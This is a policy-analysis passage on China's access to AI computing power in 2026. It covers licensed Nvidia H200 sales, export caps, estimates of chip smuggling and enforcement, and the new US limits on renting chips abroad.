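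McGuire estimated that the 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026, but that share depends heavily on the unit. The 9% figure uses total processing performance, which counts newer chips' 4-bit speed in full. If Nvidia made only B300s that year, counting 8-bit speed instead would reduce its measured output by a third and raise the H200s' share to between 13% and 14%. By memory bandwidth, the H200s would equal 27% of Nvidia's output, assuming its chips averaged the B300's 8 TB per second. By number of chips, they would equal 44% of the 6.75 million that McGuire expected Nvidia to make.

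The share of Nvidia's output that these sales would represent also depends on the output forecast. McGuire calculated that 4.5 million H200s would be 3% of Nvidia's output in 2027, which implies production of about 130 million H100e or more. Epoch AI's projection implies around 48 million H100e for that year, which would make the share about 9%.

### What happened in 2026

In early 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, excluding rented chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestically made chips about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The H200 share equals about 730,000 H200s if converted by total processing performance, or about 450,000 if converted by 8-bit speed.

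The forecast was reasonable at the time. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), and Nvidia already had 700,000 in stock. It made another 250,000 before halting production in early March to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the approvals had come and production would restart.

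By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers of the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, but China's National Development and Reform Commission reviewed every purchase individually. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported that deliveries were negligible even as more buyers received licenses.

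Beijing wanted its AI developers to have the chips they needed for training, but it also wanted them to buy Chinese ones. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a widespread worry in the Chinese debate that the H200 would make the country's AI industry dependent on a supply that Washington could cut off at will. When Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases in July, analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

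The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that a few other Chinese companies were expecting similar shipments.

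On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its revenue forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. BIS issued its rule on remote access the same week, but the rule did not change the H200 licensing policy.

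At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s. Sales before that quarter were negligible, so licensed H200s probably added around 90,000 H100e in 2026, between an eighth and a fifth of what Grunewald expected. Some of those chips may be in Hong Kong and not yet running.

Grunewald also underestimated Huawei. The forecast implied at most about 300,000 H100e of domestic Ascends, roughly a third of Epoch AI's later estimate. H200s provided about 9% of the new computing power from H200s and Ascends combined. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) similarly projects that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market.

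The US limits allowed ten companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, or 1 million in total, about eleven times as many as Nvidia seems to have sold. A forecast based only on US policy would therefore have overestimated sales about tenfold, even if it had predicted that policy perfectly.

Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive shortly before the halt. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). The halt still appears to be in place, since there was no public sign by 5 December that shipments had resumed. That was only twelve days after his return, however, and Nvidia's next quarterly results will be better evidence. A quick reversal would also be politically awkward. At a Senate hearing in early December, some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about the company's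 sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

Resuming sales could have a fast effect because Nvidia could ship chips it has already made. It held around 500,000 H200s in August, mostly built for Chinese customers. Even if all the chips sold that quarter came from this stock, more than 400,000 would remain, equal to nearly half of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

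### Whether sales replace Chinese chips or add to them

Nvidia mainly argues that a ban helps its Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for development and more programmers working on its software. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). According to McGuire, the administration approved the H200 partly because it too was concerned about Huawei's rise.

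Critics reply that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Its output depends on memory and manufacturing, so selling an H200 to Alibaba does not reduce Huawei's production. IFP adds that Beijing can guarantee demand for Chinese chips by requiring state bodies and critical industries to use them. In that case, US sales would increase China's total computing power without weakening Huawei.

The dispute depends on how much Huawei's production would fall for each dollar spent on Nvidia chips. If Chinese companies would otherwise have spent the whole $2.4 billion on Huawei's 950PR, at about $12,000 each after this year's price rises, they would have bought 200,000 chips, or 100,000 H100e, slightly more than the H200s provided. The H200 sales added no computing power if Huawei made 200,000 fewer chips as a result, and the full 90,000 H100e if its production did not change.

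The evidence from 2026 is much closer to the second case. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue was set to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion because of Chinese demand for alternatives to Nvidia. This supports Nvidia's claim about money, but Huawei also raised its prices and put off sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home. More H200s would probably have reduced the prices Huawei could charge before they reduced its chip output.

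Lower prices would still leave Huawei with less to invest, so Nvidia's sales could slow its growth in later years. The effect is probably small while state funding is plentiful and the main obstacles are HBM and foreign tools. The effect would grow if Chinese memory makers did well. Once Huawei could make more chips than its customers wanted, Nvidia's sales would displace Huawei's. The substitution argument is weak for 2026 and 2027 but could become stronger towards 2030.

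The effect on software is harder to assess. IFP accepts that a complete ban could lead Beijing to direct Huawei's chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve Huawei's programming tools faster than government offices would. But it argues that Beijing is already pushing these developers to work with Huawei's chips. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on them even though it owned Nvidia chips, and failed to complete the run. IFP also argues that better software is of little use to Huawei without enough chips to run it on.

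The critics underestimated China's willingness to restrict Nvidia chips. IFP expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink, and McGuire called the refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing then restricted the H200 for most of 2026, even though no Chinese chip matched it. That suggests Chinese officials also take the substitution argument seriously. It also makes Nvidia's strategy less promising, since a government that limits imports to protect Huawei will not let Nvidia take Huawei's customers.

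### Whether the chips come from US buyers

The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise supply them. IFP examined whether H200 sales could plausibly meet these conditions and reached different conclusions for chips in stock and chips Nvidia had yet to make.

It found little evidence of harm from sales of chips already in stock. Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. But the typical H200 rental price rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. At that rate, a chip rented out all year would earn about $35,000, more than it costs to buy. Weak sales may mean that US companies prefer to fill scarce data-centre space with newer chips.

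Some US buyers might also have wanted H200s at the price offered to China, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Large customers negotiate their own discounts, so checking this would require Nvidia's private records. Under IFP's definition, diversion occurs if even one US customer would pay the Chinese price but cannot get the chip.

There is strong evidence that making new H200s for China takes production capacity away from chips for other customers. H200s compete with newer chips for TSMC's wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of that capacity would otherwise have served US customers. Nvidia showed this trade-off in March, when it reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its new Rubin chips.

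IFP used the chips' memory requirements to calculate how much computing power the United States would lose by selling H200s to China. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E and a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, uses eight, so 100,000 H200s need as much memory as 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200, so the United States loses 1.7 H100e for every one that China gains. The ratio is close to 2 if the memory would otherwise go into AMD's or Amazon's newest chips, and 2.6 for Microsoft's. These are upper limits, because IFP assumed that HBM suppliers could not increase production.

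The loss would still be small compared with total US supply. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 used enough memory for about 190,000 B200s, or roughly 430,000 H100e, which is less than 2% of Nvidia's expected output for the year. In China, the same chips would have added new supply equal to more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output. At volumes like this, the sales themselves affect the compute gap much more than the diversion of memory does.

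Diversion matters more at the volumes in IFP's B30A scenarios. When China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, assuming fixed supply lowers the US advantage from 4.0 to 3.3. In the largest case, the same assumption turns a US lead into a Chinese one. The B30A would not waste memory as the H200 does, since two B30As use the same parts as one B300 and provide about the same computing power.

### Capping the total instead of the chip

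For most of their history, US export controls have limited the performance of each chip but not the number sold. A cap on total computing power would instead limit the combined performance of all the chips sold, however powerful each one was. According to IFP, a White House adviser moved towards this idea in October 2025, saying that the administration would approve only less advanced chips, in quantities that preserved the US lead.

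The January 2026 rule caps sales to China at 50% of US sales, measured in processing performance. Epoch AI's sales data suggest that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025. If 75% went to US data centres, the cap allows about 790,000 for China. IFP puts the upper limit at about 1 million, including a small number of AMD chips, to allow for errors in the sales data.

IFP calculated that this would give Chinese developers four times as much computing power as China could make in 2026. That estimate now looks too high, because one million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's expected output using memory from all sources, and about twice what Huawei can make without foreign HBM.

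The cap covers all shipments since the product first went on sale in the United States, so it does not reset each year. It is unlikely to grow much, because US customers now buy newer chips. If Washington allows nothing faster than the H200, licensed sales could therefore add only about 1 million H100e by 2030, less than 3% of what the world may add in 2026. The cap would limit sales much less if Washington approved a newer product, because that product would get a new allowance based on its own US sales.

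A cap could instead target the compute gap directly. If the United States wanted to gain at least *r* times as much computing power as China in a given year, the most it could allow would be:

*licensed sales = US additions ÷ r − Chinese production − smuggled chips*

On IFP's figures for 2026, a gap of 10 with no smuggling would allow sales of about 1.3 million H100e (19.6 million ÷ 10, minus 0.63 million). If smugglers took 4% of US chips, as IFP assumes in some scenarios, that would fall to about 0.3 million. Officials would therefore need good estimates of Chinese production and smuggling to set the quota, and errors in either estimate could be as large as the quota itself.

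The choice of unit would also affect which chips China bought. The table shows how a cap of 1.3 million H100e could be filled.

| Chip | Number allowed | Total memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 8.9 million | 10.6 million |
| H200 | 1.3 million | 1.9 million |
| B30A | 0.7 million | 0.8 million |

Filling the cap with H20s would provide more than five times as much memory bandwidth as filling it with H200s, so Chinese companies could run models for many more users. Restricting this use as well would require a second cap on memory bandwidth.

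A cap tied to China's own production, along the lines of the SCALE Act, would let Nvidia sell more as Huawei's output grew, which is when Nvidia's sales would be most likely to displace Chinese chips. The cap would keep sales low while Huawei remains short of memory. If the cap equalled Chinese output, imports could roughly double China's yearly supply.

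## Smuggled chips: how much they add, and what expansion or enforcement would change

Licensed H200s probably added about 90,000 H100e to China's computing power in 2026. Smugglers appear to have brought in about five times as much in 2025, including Blackwell chips that the US has never licensed for China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every estimate is an extrapolation from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found.

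### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China. Replacing the smaller smuggling figure in ChinaTalk's count with Epoch AI's raises China's owned compute from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e. Smuggled chips then make up 33% of owned compute and 22% of accessible compute.

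The estimate combines evidence of chips missing from legal supply with evidence of chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a Chinese user, so both kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

For the missing chips, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations.

| Alleged case | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | Share that Epoch AI assumes reached China |
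|---|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Half to all |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | None to all |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Varies by case |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Two unproven cases account for nine tenths of this computing power. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors explicitly say in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but not that the rest did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could find only 86,000 of them. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of the rest, but not how many, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

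Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling and for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. Its central assumption is that a quarter of diverted compute is detected, a rate it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each assumed range, about 190,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000, somewhat above Epoch AI's own median of 530,000 for this kind of evidence. Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% raises the result from 190,000 to 1.5 million, which covers nearly all of Epoch AI's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate causes most of the uncertainty.

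Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from chips on sale in China, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, with a higher limit for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20. It then scales up the total, because it assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. With typical values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, the estimate for 2024 would be about 146,000 chips. The method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

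Epoch AI averages random draws from the two results, giving more weight to the result based on missing chips. The combined median is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would be below 615,000, because both distributions have long upper tails that raise the average. Averaging also narrows the range, but the extra precision is doubtful because some of the same chips probably appear in both kinds of evidence.

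Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, providing a median of 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, so much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The three estimates share methods and sources, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

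Evidence since April could lower or raise estimates of smuggling. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, removing that case would lower the estimate based on missing chips by more than a quarter, but would not change the evidence from vendors. However, Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. If these chips match the mix in Epoch AI's database, they would equal about 430,000 H100e, more than all the allegations in the table combined. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may be among those Megaspeed purchased.

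### What trade data can show

SemiAnalysis argues that public customs records show smuggling on a larger scale. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. They put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

A mismatch like this is weak evidence on its own, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. If a Taiwanese company sells an ordinary office server to a distributor in Malaysia, who legally sells it on to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Even a ratio of 75 could arise without smuggling if most Taiwanese servers reached China through other countries. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

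Their evidence on prices is stronger. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Eight B300s at $40,000 each would cost $320,000 before the other parts of the server, so the price fits advanced AI servers much better than ordinary ones. Some of the shipments may still have been legal, because the import figures may include some of the H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence.

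Epoch AI's two largest cases imply manufacturers' prices of about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. At those prices, the $11 billion would buy 600,000 to 700,000 H100e if all of it went on AI servers. Resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, and if importers declared those, the same money would buy only 300,000 to 500,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100e, is within the combined range, so the trade data suggest that smuggling continued at a similar rate in 2026, but they cannot show whether it grew.

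Epoch AI found a smaller mismatch for earlier years. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same range of prices, the difference would pay for 90,000 to 210,000 H100e, or between a seventh and a third of Epoch AI's total.

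C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched government records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. The search covered only six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so a low total like this is not evidence that smuggling is rare.

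### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into H100-equivalents

SemiAnalysis also estimates, from its own tracking of chip production and deliveries, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The figure excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Most of the underlying data are private.

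Power is an imprecise measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The 1.5 gigawatts could also cover either the chips alone or everything in the data centre, including other server parts, networking and cooling. The table shows both readings for an older and a newer mix of chips. The power figures are round assumptions, and each B200 counts as 2.3 H100e.

| Mix of chips | What the power covers | Power per chip | Number of chips | Computing power (H100e) |
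|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Whole data centre | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| B200 | Whole data centre | 1.9 kW | 0.8 million | 1.8 million |
| H100 and H200 | Chips only | 0.7 kW | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| B200 | Chips only | 1.0 kW | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |

If the power figure covers whole data centres, an even split between the older and newer chips would be about 1.5 million H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes about 1 kW per chip, which matches the last row.

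Two other figures help check these assumptions. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts 80,000 chips in that case, half of them B200s, which would need about 130 megawatts at the table's whole-data-centre rates. Epoch AI's worldwide total implies less power per unit of computing than the table's rates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, or at least 0.67 kW each. At that average, 1.5 gigawatts would be at most 2.2 million H100e.

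Epoch AI's estimate runs to the end of 2025, more than ten months before SemiAnalysis published its figure. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, Epoch AI's median would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.0 million. Both whole-data-centre conversions of SemiAnalysis's figure fall within that range, but both chips-only conversions exceed it. The two estimates are therefore compatible, though SemiAnalysis's figure suggests that the true total is above Epoch AI's median.

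### Three paths to 2028

The paths below illustrate what different rates of smuggling would add and are not forecasts. All of them assume that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2026, the same as in 2025. Smuggling then ends, continues at that rate, or grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world chip sales. All of them also assume that Chinese chipmakers add 1 million H100e a year, close to what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in both 2026 and 2028, and that there are no licensed sales.

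| Path | Smuggled in 2027 (million H100e) | Smuggled in 2028 | China's additions in 2027 | China's additions in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling ends | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Continues at the 2025 rate | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Grows with world output | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Ending smuggling would cut the computing power China adds each year by about a third, compared with letting smuggling continue at the present rate. China's total stock would change less, because it would already hold about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026. Two years later, China would own about 5.5 million if smuggling ended and 6.4 million if it continued, a difference of 15%.

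Growth in smuggling would make a much larger difference. On the third path, smuggled chips supply three quarters of the computing power China adds in 2028, although smugglers take the same share of world output as in 2026, a little over 1%. But they would need several times as much money. At manufacturers' prices of $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, 3 million H100e would cost $45 billion to $54 billion before any markup, so the path is realistic only if newer chips become much cheaper per unit of computing.

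The third path could also start from a higher level. If smuggling had already kept pace with world output in 2026, it would have brought in 1.2 million H100e that year, and the path would reach 7.5 million in 2028. IFP's assumption that smugglers take 4% of US-designed chips gives a similar figure for 2026, about 1 million.

The net effect of ending smuggling would depend on how much of the lost compute buyers could replace. Huawei could not make many more chips for them because it is short of memory, and a crackdown that also stopped smuggled HBM would reduce its output. But if the US and Chinese governments both let Nvidia sell its remaining stock of H200s, those chips would replace most of a year's smuggled compute. Some buyers would also try to rent chips abroad, where the November 2026 rule now limits large customers.

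### What enforcement could change

On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the companies now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and that BIS will deny applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place.

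The listing will probably reduce the total flow only modestly. Even if all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, they would make up only about 17% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The listing does not remove chips already in China, and while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, it applies only to the companies it names, not to their subsidiaries. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed the listing for months after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS about the investigation.

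Action by suppliers could matter more. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 26 November 2026) reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Unlike the Entity List, the halt applies to every buyer in those countries, so it would reduce diversion even by companies that nobody suspects. It also stops deliveries to legitimate data centres, so a long halt would be costly.

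Nanos and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the halt will stop most smuggling. They believe the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which a halt in Southeast Asia would not affect. They also report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Some of those chips could end up in China, so smuggling might rise for a few months before the lack of new deliveries reduced it.

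Location checks, in which a chip regularly confirms roughly where it is, would make missing chips easier to detect, and Nvidia or BIS could avoid sending people to count servers. Such checks might have taken only days to settle the Megaspeed dispute, in which Nvidia's count changed after it visited more warehouses. Nvidia increased its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites. How much location checks reduce smuggling will depend on how many chips they cover and what happens when a chip fails. If they apply mainly to new chips, they will affect China's additions in 2027 and 2028 but not the chips it already has.

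C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also recommends stronger checks on intermediaries, so that sellers verify buyers before delivery. This could help, because two of the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list account for most of the known compute. But large operations may be easier to discover. If most undetected chips pass through many small sellers, stopping a few big buyers would have less effect than the list suggests.

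If all these measures together halved smuggling in 2027, China would add about 240,000 fewer H100e that year (about 16%) than on the path where smuggling continues. Rhodium projects a much larger effect from strict enforcement, with the compute gap doubling from 6 to 12 in 2027, but its scenario also restricts rental abroad and ends H200 licences.

### What prices can show

Prices would probably reveal a fall in smuggling sooner than seizures or customs data. Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This premium shows that controls restrict supply, because buyers would not pay it if they could order legally. It also means that a given budget buys only half to two thirds as much compute as it would at the manufacturer's price. But *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) found sales of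 at least $1 billion in three months and described the B200 as widely available that year.

Even with the premium, smuggled chips cost roughly $23,000 to $36,000 per H100e, compared with about $75,000 for Huawei's best chip, the 950DT, at its recent price. The price of smuggled chips could double again before buyers who need computing power for training would get more for their money from the 950DT. Buyers who mainly need memory bandwidth have less reason to pay the premium, since smuggled chips and the 950DT already cost about the same per unit of bandwidth.

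The premium is more informative than the price itself, because a worldwide shortage raises chip prices everywhere without any change in enforcement. If the Chinese price rises while the price elsewhere stays flat, either smuggling has become harder or Chinese demand has grown. A falling premium is just as ambiguous, because licensed sales can lower it even if smuggling gets no easier. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, when the US government said it would allow H20 sales again. A rise in the premium in early 2027, with H200 shipments still halted and American prices steady, would be fairly good evidence that the supplier halts were working.

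## Renting chips abroad: the channel that the November 2026 rule aims to close

Forecasts of the compute China owns differ from forecasts of the compute it can access mainly because Chinese firms rent chips abroad. The US limited how many H200s each approved Chinese customer could import, but until November 2026 the same customer could rent any number of the faster Blackwell chips, which it could not buy. By ChinaTalk's count in early 2026, rented chips made up more than a third of the compute available to Chinese firms.

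### Estimates of rented compute

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would give a figure. Estimates therefore range from well under 1 million to 9 million H100e.

The figure of 9 million H100e is an upper bound from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). King starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. American frontier developers use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. Some of these belong to Nvidia customers that Epoch AI could not identify. King sorts through this group and arrives at 9 million.

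Chinese firms could rent 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented anything, because that is roughly the whole rental market. The cost also rules it out. At $4 an hour, the typical price of an H200 in late 2025, renting that much for a year would cost about $315 billion, more than the $295 billion in Beijing's five-year national data-centre plan.

King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is based on rentals that journalists have confirmed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. A count of known deals is normally too low, because some deals stay secret. But some of the reported Malaysian capacity may not have been running yet, which would inflate the count.

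ChinaTalk's simulation, which gave a median of about 1 million H100e, starts with clusters built for Chinese companies abroad. The most uncertain of these is one that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applies the multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A multiplier of about 1.5 would raise King's 670,000 to ChinaTalk's median, so the two estimates are easy to reconcile. However, they rely on much of the same reporting, and neither contains much information about the smaller cloud companies. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing these companies for access, but could not find out how many companies agreed.

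The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much compute rentals add. King calculates that ChinaTalk's 1 million rented chips would raise China's compute by at least 80%, but the increase is 57% using ChinaTalk's own figure of 1.8 million chips inside China. King must be using a lower figure for owned compute.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. A reader disputed this, probably correctly. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so that delay hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that many Chinese companies already train their models on capacity rented abroad.

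### What the November rule restricts

Chinese companies could not easily avoid the rule's licence threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, by splitting a large rental into small ones. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Renting 1 million H100e without crossing the threshold would therefore take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. Chinese firms could run smaller models that way, but they could not train a frontier model on clusters that small.

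The rule is also hard to avoid by using intermediaries, because it covers "direct or indirect access" and requires sellers to check who owns and controls their customers. Hong Kong companies count as Chinese. Chips installed in a foreign-made server are still covered, because BIS has not exempted products with only a small share of American content.

The rule is weaker against chips already in place. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers risk restrictions on future exports if they miss the February 2027 licence deadline. That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for an owner with no plans to expand, who might keep a Chinese tenant until the chips wear out. Forecasters who remove all rented compute in February 2027 are therefore assuming more than the rule guarantees.

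### Remaining gaps and the Remote Access Security Act

The rule's biggest gap is the United States itself, which has about 75% of the world's AI compute by IFP's estimate. Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres there. Renting from an existing American data centre also seems to remain legal and would be much faster than building one. But Chinese customers would have to compete for scarce space, and American cloud companies may not want the political trouble.

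Two other gaps depend on enforcement. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, but the chips used to recommend videos on a social media app can also train a language model. A company like ByteDance needs many chips for both purposes, so inspectors would have to know how it was using the ones it rented. The rule also identifies Chinese companies by the location of their headquarters or ultimate parent. A developer that moved both to Singapore might avoid the rule, unless BIS treated the move as a sham.

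The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access. BIS could then regulate a Chinese company's use of chips that never leave the United States, which it cannot do by controlling shipments. The Act would also give any rental controls a firmer legal basis, since BIS held for years that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Passing the Act would not close the American gap immediately, because BIS would still have to write a rule.

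The bill was still pending in early December 2026 and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Most House members of both parties voted for it, so a new House would probably pass it again, but starting over could delay it by months.

### Nvidia's 51% condition and the first reactions

Nvidia had reportedly begun to limit rentals before BIS acted. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan, Nvidia's sales staff gave this requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the requirement as a revenue threshold and quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business".

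Nvidia's condition limits the Chinese share of a company's business but not the amount of compute. A cloud company with 10,000 B300s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, about 22 times the threshold that BIS set two weeks later. For most large rentals, the BIS rule is now the tighter limit. Nvidia's condition would matter again if BIS approved rentals freely, because companies that serve almost only Chinese tenants would have to find as much business from other customers.

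Suppliers and lenders reacted within days of the rule. Nvidia stopped shipping AI GPUs to Southeast Asia, which affected server makers including Dell and Supermicro (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Both have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues.

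Loans may matter more than licences, because a data centre that loses its financing in December 2026 will not open in 2027 or 2028, even if BIS later approves its Chinese customers. If operators with Chinese tenants sell off their chips and smugglers bring some into China, those chips would move from China's rented compute to its owned compute. The total compute China can access would not change, but it would have those chips permanently.

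### Four policies on rented capacity

The table shows how much compute China could have at the end of 2027 under different rental policies. It assumes that China was renting 1.5 million H100e when the rule took effect and would be renting 3 million by the end of 2027 without it. Both figures are illustrative. Owned compute is 5 million H100e in every row, which assumes that smuggling continues at its 2025 rate and licensed sales do not resume.

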